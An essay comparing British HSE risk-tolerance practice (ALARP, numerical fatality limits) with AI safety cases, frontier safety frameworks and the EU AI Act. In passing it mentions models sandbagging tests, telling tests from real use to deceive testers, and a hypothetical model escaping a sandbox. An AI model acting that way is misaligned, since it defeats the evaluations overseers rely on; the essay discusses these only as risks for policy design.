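The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced in 2024 that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists the nuclear, petrochemical, rail, car, civil aviation, defence and healthcare industries as precedents. Neither the definition nor the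 list mentions HSE or ALARP.

The defence definition does not specify how safe a system must be. The 1974 Act sets much of that standard for British workplaces. No equivalent law covers AI, so whoever writes the safety case has to choose a standard.

Buhl and colleagues, who worked at GovAI, took "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. As an illustration, they defined unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They noted that other industries commonly use three regions of risk, with an ALARP duty in the middle one, but their illustration has only one limit.

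That limit is very strict by HSE's standards. If we extend HSE's criterion for major industrial sites to accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, it allows a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE's circular for chemical sites assumed that the broadly acceptable region for such accidents began about a hundred times lower, which gives

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Buhl and colleagues therefore set the threshold for unacceptable risk at about the level where HSE's inspectors would have stopped asking for more than good practice. It is difficult to prove that a model meets this limit, but a developer who could do so would have little left to do under ALARP.

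In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint paper by GovAI and AISI researchers, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) claimed only that a model posed no "unacceptable cyber risk". They avoided a numerical limit because it would have suggested more rigour than the available tests could provide.

By 2025, AISI had not settled what "safe" should mean in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) argued that safety cases could support the Seoul commitments. A post about the same work, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), said that a developer first needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, but listed how to specify that claim among the unsolved problems. AISI's research had meanwhile moved on to harder cases, such as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which relies on a method where AIs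 argue with each other to help people supervise them.

The University of York has long researched safety cases in other industries. Its BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument connects several arguments that AI researchers tend to make separately. The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and the "tolerable residual risk" are shared fairly among everyone affected. The next level covers the whole system, such as a ferry with its crew and passengers, and the level below that covers the AI models inside it. Habli and colleagues wanted this structure because a model's safety depends on where people use it.

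*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a later York paper, criticises AI safety cases for departing from established practice and offers its own model argument.

| Work | Top claim | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | The system "does not pose unacceptable risk" | Acceptable risk, with a threshold as an illustration |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Acceptable risk, without a number |
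| Habli and colleagues, 2025, on whole systems | The system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its life | Sufficient safety, defined case by case |
| Habli and colleagues, 2025, on general-purpose models | The model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes" | Acceptable outcomes, which the writer must define |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | No catastrophe, with ALARP in the risk assessment |

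None of these top claims includes ALARP. Some writers instead define "safe enough" by comparison. Buhl and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which often have to be at least as safe as a human driver. In one of York's examples, a satellite that detects wildfires must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer can get from a claim about risk to a test result. They call it an inability argument because it should hold even if the model has no safeguards. In simplified form, it runs:

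1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It would pose such a risk only by enabling familiar kinds of attack or new ones.
3. For familiar attacks, it is enough to rule out the easiest ways in which the model could help. One is to help a technical person with no cybersecurity expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. The model cannot raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
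5. If it could, it would do well at "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
6. The model scored no higher than an apprentice on those exercises.

The developer cannot test against future kinds of attack, so it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if they appear and take the model offline in an emergency.

Suppose that, of 50 exercises, an apprentice with a search engine solves 30, the non-expert solves 10, and the model solves 18. The last claim is then true. To accept the first claim, a reader must also assume that the testers brought out everything the model can do, that the exercises resemble real attacks, that 30 is a fair score for an apprentice, that the route to harm the developer chose is the easiest one, and that monitoring would catch new attacks in time.

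Goemans and colleagues list many reasons for doubting a step in a safety case, which they call "defeaters". For example, a developer in a hurry to release a model might choose exercises that the model is bad at, or a hostile government might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds and outside reviewers as partial remedies.

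They treat each claim as simply true or false, but recommend that later work attach probabilities. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five assumptions above, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If one of them fails, the test score no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. An argument with a 23% chance of containing a gap cannot by itself establish that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million.

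AISI recognised that an inability argument gets weaker as a model's scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests then matter more. It expected developers of more capable models to argue that their safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues also expected inability arguments to stop working eventually. They largely have for cyberattacks, since the strongest models of 2026 are far better at exploiting software flaws than the apprentice in the template.

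### Where the ALARP argument would go

The template does not cover whether the developer could easily make the model safer. Goemans and colleagues assumed that someone else had already weighed the benefits of AI and decided how much risk was acceptable.

To satisfy ALARP, the developer would also need to claim, directly under the top claim and beside the argument about ability, that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce cyber risk. A score of 18 out of 50 cannot support that claim. The developer would need to list further measures, such as a slower release or identity checks for people who ask for help with attacks, and show gross disproportion for each one it rejected.

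This could change the decision. A model that makes a novice almost as good as an apprentice passes the template's test but might still enable some attacks. If a cheap identity check would prevent most of those attacks, the ALARP argument fails until the developer adds the check.

The same gap appears in one of York's examples, an AI system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Clinicians made large changes between consecutive doses in 3% of cases, while the original system recommended them in 35% of the same cases. Engineers gave the system information about how much the dose was changing and penalised large changes during training, which cut the system's rate to 8%.

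This is good evidence that the engineers understood the hazard and reduced it at its source. An ALARP argument would also need a reason for stopping at 8%. A heavier penalty might have brought the figure closer to 3%, or it might have stopped the system from changing doses quickly when patients needed it.

Feakins and colleagues do use ALARP, but for a problem it does not solve well. They observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the harm would appear to be infinite and the risk assessment would break down. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may release the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate. The developer therefore needs a finite estimate of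 the harm to apply the test.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Critics including Leveson also point out that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues accept this, but reply that such evidence is hard to produce and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. This is a weak reply to a charge of confirmation bias, since the practitioners may be subject to it too. The lack of evidence matters a good deal for AI, because researchers justify AI safety cases largely by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues add that this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt those industries'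 methods.

The charge of bias itself has better replies. The writer of a safety case is supposed to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and using defeaters requires the writer to state what could be wrong with the argument. Buhl and colleagues propose that different people write, review and attack the case. AISI also wants "countercases", which are arguments that the system is dangerous, and red teams that try to break the safeguards. If a red team fails, the developer still has to show that the team was skilled and had a good reason to try hard.

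Confirmation bias is probably a greater danger in AI than in a chemical plant. AI developers often design the tests as well as the system, and no long-established standards prescribe which tests to use. Unlike a pressure vessel, a model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of the time, but it would be risky to assume the same of much more capable ones.

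AI developers can easily attack their own models thousands of times, which gives them an advantage over nuclear operators, who cannot melt down a reactor to test its safety case. A developer who presents only favourable evidence therefore has less excuse than a nuclear operator would.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. When engineers and officials prepared it, Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years, and many of those involved already assumed that the aircraft was safe. The case became a paperwork exercise and missed the danger.

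Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can degenerate in this way. They reply that the document matters less than the habit of thinking about safety continually and openly, and that things go wrong when people write the document without having the habit. This is true, but so it is of almost any method. If deadlines and routine often turn safety cases into paperwork, that is a reason to doubt them even if they work well when careful people write them.

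Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers risk the same "paper safety", because most AI safety cases concern a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has shown much less. They also fault Goemans and colleagues for supporting a claim about new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. This criticism seems fair, since monitoring detects an attack only once it has begun, and Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come too fast for a response.

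The criticism applies better to the early templates than to the wider proposal. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to sketch the safety case during training, use it to decide on safeguards, and update it after release if, for example, someone found a new way around the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that their template covered only the decision to release a model.

Even so, the Nimrod's problem applies strongly to AI. Developers do not choose a large model's abilities one by one, as engineers choose the parts of an engine, and they discover many of those abilities by testing the model after it is built. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety may be one of the hardest things to achieve with frontier models. They suggest putting more of the safety design effort into the systems built around a model.

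Some AI safety researchers would rather do without safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt thinks they are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The argument in a safety case is also useful, because a score of 18 out of 50 means very little until someone explains what it implies about real attacks. Other people can then look for mistakes in the explanation.

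### Cases written for the regulator

In the summary of the 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review, Fingleton proposed returning safety cases to their original purpose as documents for the operator's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". This fits the Review's wider criticism that the nuclear system punishes failure but cannot reward success. People protect themselves with complicated procedures, and can excuse a poor result by saying they followed the process. An operator in this position has little reason to check that the people running the plant can use the safety case.

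In principle, one document could serve both purposes. An inspector needs to see the operator's reasoning before a plant opens, and the reasoning the staff actually use would be the most informative. But it is harder for the operator to keep the document short and frank when the inspector can refuse permission.

For now, this criticism applies less to AI. No regulator has to approve a safety case before a company releases a frontier model, and in 2025 AISI expected safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside companies. A developer could write a short one that its engineers would use. But a company may write a safety case to justify a release its managers have already decided on, and its own reviewers may be easier to satisfy than ONR.

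If governments made safety cases compulsory, AI developers could be in the same position as nuclear operators. Buhl and colleagues warned that reviewing each case would require a lot of time and judgement from regulators, and that they would sometimes approve inadequate ones. They suggested using safety cases for the newest models, then switching to specific rules for later models of similar ability once best practices were clear. HSE similarly accepts good practice from most employers instead of asking each to argue from first principles.

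## Whether numerical limits can be set for AI risk

The Seoul commitments contain no figures. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may state them as capabilities instead of probabilities of harm. HSE's scheme has a number at each boundary, although regulators also rely heavily on judgement.

Since the summit, researchers have proposed several ways to put numbers on AI risk. Anyone can borrow a limit from HSE, but it is much harder to find out whether a model meets it. For the worst risks, nobody can yet do this accurately enough for a strict limit.

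### From a limit on harm to a test of a model

Koessler and colleagues would use numerical risk limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, and only secondarily to decide whether to release a model. A company or regulator first sets a limit, for example that an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than some number of percentage points. Analysts then map the ways the system's abilities could lead to that damage. Finally, they work backwards to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. This level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it.

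Suppose that the limit is one extra biological attack every 10,000 years, and that ten groups a year would attempt an attack with the system's help. The system may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than

1/10,000 ÷ 10 = 1/100,000.

No experiment with human volunteers could detect such a small increase, so the analysts would have to judge which measurable ability corresponds to it. This is still guesswork, but the method lets other people see where the guess is.

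With this method, a company can also state its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and see whether it is being much stricter about one than the other. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster, without asking how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

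For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if the capability has large benefits or the estimate seems unreliable. This approach is sensible when estimates are poor, but it also makes inconvenient estimates easy to ignore.

A more recent proposal tries to fill in the numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by each success. They do this with and without AI and take the difference. For example, suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5m. If AI increases the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the added harm is

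(1,200 × 3% × $5m) − (1,000 × 2% × $5m) = $80m per year.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. Restricting the model to trusted customers lowers the result, while publishing its weights may raise it, because people can then remove the safeguards.

They tried the method on cyberattacks, where there is at least some evidence about existing harm. By one estimate, cybercrime costs about $500bn a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1tn. For AI's contribution, they used their own illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a limit. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and based the threshold on whether AI progress was speeding up. So the method produced a rough figure for only one of the three risks that the main companies track.

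### The Berkeley thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, defines "intolerable", the word used in the Seoul commitments, much more broadly than HSE's limits for deaths. Its definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, inequality and unwelcome changes in social values.

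Most of their thresholds are qualitative. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers. In a case study, Raman and colleagues suggest figures for "substantially", including an increase of at least 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success.

The 25-point figure limits how much a model may raise an attacker's chance of success, but it does not limit the overall risk. A model that raised that chance from 1% to 25% would add 24 points, just under the threshold. With ten attempts a year, successful attacks would rise from an average of one every ten years to 2.5 a year. The model might still fail another of their tests, such as whether it brings a non-expert halfway to an expert's level. But the 25-point figure does not by itself provide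 the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues want, because it does not account for how many people will try or how many would die.

Their other main figure concerns models that deceive the people testing them. A model guessing at random whether it is in a test or in real use would be right half the time. Raman and colleagues would treat a model that is right at least 60% of the time as an intolerable risk, unless there is strong evidence that its aims are safe. They have little confidence in this number and admit that a deceptive model could defeat the test by answering at random.

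Other countries' reactor regulations may be a better precedent. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American regulators limit the chance of damage to a reactor's core to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release to 1 in 1,000,000. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

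Core damage in a nuclear reactor can lead to a disaster but need not kill anyone. An AI regulator could likewise limit the chance that someone steals a model's weights or uses the model to obtain a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think that such events are usually easier to estimate than deaths, but that it is harder to decide how often to allow them. Someone still has to judge how many of these events would lead to deaths.

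Behrens and Özcan also observe that numerical limits matter less in British nuclear regulation, where operators mainly have to show that risks are ALARP. A developer who copied only HSE's figures would be copying the less demanding part of the British system.

### HSE's limits and a catastrophe that kills everyone

Some researchers worry that AI could cause human extinction. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. By that standard alone, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year would be just tolerable, although it adds up to about 1% over a century.

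HSE's criterion for large accidents gives a very different answer. Extended along a line with a slope of −1, it allows an accident that kills N people at a frequency of 0.01/N per year. For a million deaths, this is 1 in 100 million per year. For the world's population of about eight billion, it is

0.01/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a trillion per year,

or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The limit for individuals is 80 million times more lenient.

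HSE did not intend anyone to apply the criterion this far beyond major industrial sites. Neither number is HSE's view of how much extinction risk people should tolerate.

The gap between them has a simple cause. For an accident that kills everyone it threatens, the individual limit divided by the societal one is

(1/10,000) ÷ (0.01/N) = N/100.

The individual and societal limits are equally strict if an accident threatens a hundred people, and the societal limit is stricter if it threatens more. The individual limit protects each person without regard to how many others die at the same time. Applied to the whole world, it allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year, while the societal limit allows an average of one death a century. Anyone applying "the HSE limit" to an AI catastrophe first has to decide whether the risk to each person or the number of people killed at once matters more.

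They also have to decide how much worse it is when many people die together. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit that falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The table extends it alongside HSE's criterion:

| Deaths in one accident | HSE's criterion, per year | Dutch nuclear limit, per year |
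|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

At a thousand deaths the limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and at eight billion by a factor of 80 billion. The lower rows are calculated and don't reflect actual policy. But regulators disagree even about accidents of a size they have to plan for. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident with 1,000 deaths becomes unacceptable at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, and 1 in a billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

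The stretched criterion might also rule out activities that governments already allow. Raman and colleagues mention a study by Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. HSE's line would allow 80 million deaths only once in 8 billion years, which is about 600,000 times less often than even the study's lowest estimate. Other researchers strongly disputed the study's assumptions, but laboratories would meet the limit only if that lowest estimate were too high by the same factor.

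A limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. HSE's criterion applies to a single site. If twenty AI developers each created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 1 in 500. Risks also add up within a company that has separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the sum.

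### What the experts in one survey wanted

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to give their views in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

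| Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within limits | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Limits from other industries do not apply well to AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
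| A company must not deploy a system that exceeds a risk limit | 0.00 |
| Limits should reflect the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

The experts liked HSE's use of an upper and a lower limit more than its method of choosing the figures, which relied heavily on risks that people already ran. They also supported numerical limits noticeably less than limits in general. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement.

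The experts' rating for a strict ban on deployment is the most striking result, because a limit that a company may exceed after further thought is quite different from HSE's upper limit, which allows only narrow exceptions. They gave this rating mainly because they considered current estimates unreliable, so they might accept a stricter rule if the estimates improved.

The survey is better evidence of how these experts thought thresholds should be designed than of whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their wording may have suggested so. Only about 120 people answered the questions about how many limits there should be, all before companies had published most of their frameworks.

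### The case against numbers

The most obvious objection is that there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed this with specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries at the Paris summit. According to the organisers, some participants thought AI was too new, too changeable and too general in its uses for the precise limits those industries have. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

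The reply is right that regulators need not wait for disasters. HSE went ahead with its nuclear limits despite the same complaint about uncertainty. But a reactor's designers could measure how often pumps and valves failed, then combine the results. AI developers have few components whose failure rates they can measure. They can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but not how likely an unfamiliar ability is to appear in the next model.

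Misuse also differs from a pump failure because someone who wants to misuse a model will try another method if the first one is blocked. A failure rate from last year's tests may therefore be far too low for this year's attackers. Continuing to test and revise the estimate partly addresses this. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should be set without counting safeguards at all, because people could get around almost all of those available in early 2025. This differs sharply from HSE's method, which is to assess the risk that remains after controls.

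The companies and governments that would make the estimates also have different parts of the evidence. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while intelligence agencies know more about who might want to carry out an attack. A developer working alone could easily be wrong about the number of attempted attacks by a factor of ten, even if it had measured its model's abilities perfectly.

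The usual substitute for an accident record is to ask experts. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a biological attack into five stages (forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it) and asking different people about each. This makes very small probabilities easier to think about. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each stage, the chance of getting through all five is

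(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000.

Estimating each stage separately also makes it harder to adjust the answer to suit the company, because no single expert produces the final number. But small errors multiply across stages. If experts estimate a 1 in 10 chance at each of five stages and the true chance is 2 in 10, the overall probability is 32 times their estimate. Experts who share an optimistic view of how difficult the work is would probably make the same mistake at every stage.

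Manipulation is a serious concern because a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues admit this and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Vague thresholds can be manipulated too, because a company that wants to release a model can interpret "severe" to suit itself. That company will be harder to prove wrong than one that has published its assumptions.

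### Ranges, added risk and other harms

Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure, but someone has to decide how to compare the range with the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and the estimate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is at the limit, and the upper end is ten times the limit. Raman and colleagues suggest that a company in this position should collect more data before concluding that the risk is below the limit. This gives companies a reason to reduce their uncertainty, although for some risks no affordable study would reduce it enough.

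Rough estimates are more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is low enough. If every credible estimate of the chance of extinction were above 1 in a million per year, those estimates would be enough to show that the risk exceeded a limit of 1 in 800 billion, even if none of them was precise. But a developer with a much safer model could not prove that the model met this limit, because the chance of a mistake in the developer's reasoning would be far larger than the risk it was trying to rule out.

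For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would limit the risk added by AI instead of the total risk. This avoids blaming a developer for crimes that would have happened anyway. They want the added risk measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The weakness of a limit on added risk is the choice of starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. If each new model may add 5% to the risk from the last one, the risk will double after about fifteen models without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed starting point prevents this. Under its October 2024 policy,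 Anthropic did something similar, comparing models with the information available on the internet in about 2023.

Finally, a limit on fatalities would not cover many of the harms that people fear from AI, such as unfair credit decisions or the loss of trust in news. HSE did not rely solely on its limits for deaths. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with harms that are easy to count without neglecting the others, and the surveyed experts wanted separate limits for different harms (1.22). Money works reasonably well as a unit for cybercrime but badly for discrimination, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that tests of a model's abilities can reveal risks to fundamental rights.

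General-purpose models add a further difficulty because their effects are too varied to list. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit can specify which effects count, such as harm that follows directly from a model's use within twelve months. The choice of period matters because a biological weapon might take several years to develop, and the most serious harm would then fall outside a twelve-month period.

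The case for numerical limits is therefore strongest for familiar harms such as fraud and ransomware, where losses can be counted and a bad estimate will show up within a few years. A numerical limit on extinction risk can make clear how much risk someone will accept, but no test can confirm that a model meets it.

### What a developer means by "low"

Developers still define their own thresholds mostly in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. The phrase describes a real danger, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a score of 0% for numerical risk tolerance to a framework that defines its thresholds by "severe public safety risks", the wording that Amazon uses.

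The wording also makes companies hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm is expected, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

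A one-word rating is even harder to interpret. Microsoft's framework, for example, has four risk levels, from low to critical. Suppose a developer rates a new model's risk as "low" after testing it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The new model breaks out in 2 of 100 tests, while the previous model broke out in 30.

This would be a large improvement, and good evidence that the newer model misbehaves less in such tests. To derive a probability of harm from it, the developer would also have to estimate how often the model meets similar situations in real use, how often its misbehaviour would get past other safeguards, and how much damage would follow. If the model could tell it was being tested, a possibility that worries Raman and colleagues, its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

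Without a number, "low" could mean almost anything on HSE's scale. Most people would call an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 low, yet it is the most HSE would normally tolerate for a member of the public. A chance of 1 in 1,000,000 is also low, and at that level HSE would usually ask only for good practice. Koessler and colleagues note that purely verbal risk limits seem to be very uncommon in regulation.

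The developer could attach a numerical range to the word "intolerable", as HSE did for reactor accidents in 1988, even if the top of the range were a hundred times the bottom. Outsiders could then compare the range with the one for the next model and ask why it had changed, although a range that wide would not settle whether a model was safe enough.

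## Whether developers should keep reducing risk below the threshold

Most activities in the British nuclear industry fall in HSE's middle region, where a risk is low enough to tolerate but the operator must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The Seoul commitments have no such region. A signatory must keep severe risks below its threshold, but the commitments require little beyond that.

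The two systems differ most on whether developers must keep reducing risk once it is below the threshold. For a member of the public, HSE's middle region runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year down to 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose two developers set the same threshold at the top of that range. One creates a risk just below the threshold, and the other creates a risk ninety times lower. Both have kept the Seoul promise equally well, but under the 1974 Act the first would have to explain why it had not done what the second did.

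Koessler and colleagues treat ALARP and risk thresholds as different kinds of criteria for accepting a risk. Other criteria include using the best available technology and getting the consent of the people affected. A regulator can combine several criteria, as HSE does by setting an upper limit on risk and requiring further reduction below it.

### What commitment V adds

Commitment V comes closest to a continuing duty. In AGORA's copy, the companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and make safeguards effective. They also promise to identify more safeguards "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds".

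A company can get better at managing a risk without reducing it. Suppose a developer invents a monitoring tool that catches twice as many attempts at misuse as its current one. It has invested in its abilities, as commitment V requires, but it need not use the tool if its risks were already below the threshold. The companies also promise only to "take into account" emerging best practice, whereas HSE normally expects employers to follow recognised good practice.

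Commitment VII, on transparency, includes a test of disproportion. It lets a company withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The first five commitments don't require companies to weigh their own costs against the benefit to society in this way when they choose safeguards.

Commitment V goes further than ALARP in one respect, since ALARP does not oblige an employer to fund research into precautions that nobody has invented. Many of the safeguards that very capable models will need may not exist yet, so a promise to invest could matter more than a duty to install what is available. But the companies named no amount, and an outsider could hardly tell if one of them had broken the promise.

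### The case for a continuing duty

A developer whose risk is below its threshold may leave cheap, effective safeguards unused. An ALARP duty would cover these safeguards, because they are the hardest to justify refusing.

The duty would also become stricter without anyone having to rewrite it. If a better filter appears or an existing one gets cheaper, a measure that was once grossly disproportionate may become compulsory. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who profits from the model and knows most about it. At present, an outsider who thinks a model could be safer has to make the case with far less information.

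In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) add that ALARP suits AI's "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms, because it generally lets people demand more spending per unit of safety as the risk grows. They were writing about AI in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, but the argument applies at least as well to biological weapons.

However, the sums involved can be surprisingly small. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. At £2m per death and with a factor of 10, the most an operator at that limit would have to spend to remove the risk completely is

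50 × 1/5,000 × £2m × 10 = £200,000 per year,

leaving aside injuries and damage. The answer is the same for larger accidents if the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. A leading AI company would barely notice the expense.

If AI thresholds were as strict as HSE's limits, a duty to weigh the cost of reducing risk further below them would add little. It would add much more below a capability threshold, where the actual risk could be far above anything HSE would tolerate. HSE also treats these cost calculations as secondary to established good practice.

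### "As far as possible" in European law

European legislators have already argued about how far AI providers should reduce risk. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, should reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution.

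Their evidence came from medical devices. An international standard had interpreted the same phrase much like ALARP, so manufacturers could consider costs as long as they gave safety much more weight. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standards body later clarified that in Europe there was no "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported that they were unsure when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put any cost calculations in a separate document.

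This is fairly good evidence that companies will keep considering costs whatever the rule, and that a rule against doing so encourages them to hide their reasoning. It doesn't show whether the devices became more or less safe. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, in which providers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and the remaining risks would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They thought ALARP would express the same caution at least as well.

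They also took seriously the objection that engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, and that companies tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. But reducing risk "as far as possible" still requires somebody to decide where to stop.

The final Act adopted "technically feasible" but not "reasonably", and the passage that Koessler and colleagues quote requires only that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), nevertheless interprets the Act as an ALARP regime, in which providers must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This goes beyond the wording, because a measure can be technically feasible but absurdly expensive, and a risk can be acceptable before the provider has run out of reasonable measures. Teichmann's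 source for gross disproportion is a paper about investment risk.

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, and their developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's first commitment aims to ensure that the most serious risks "are acceptable". But in the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

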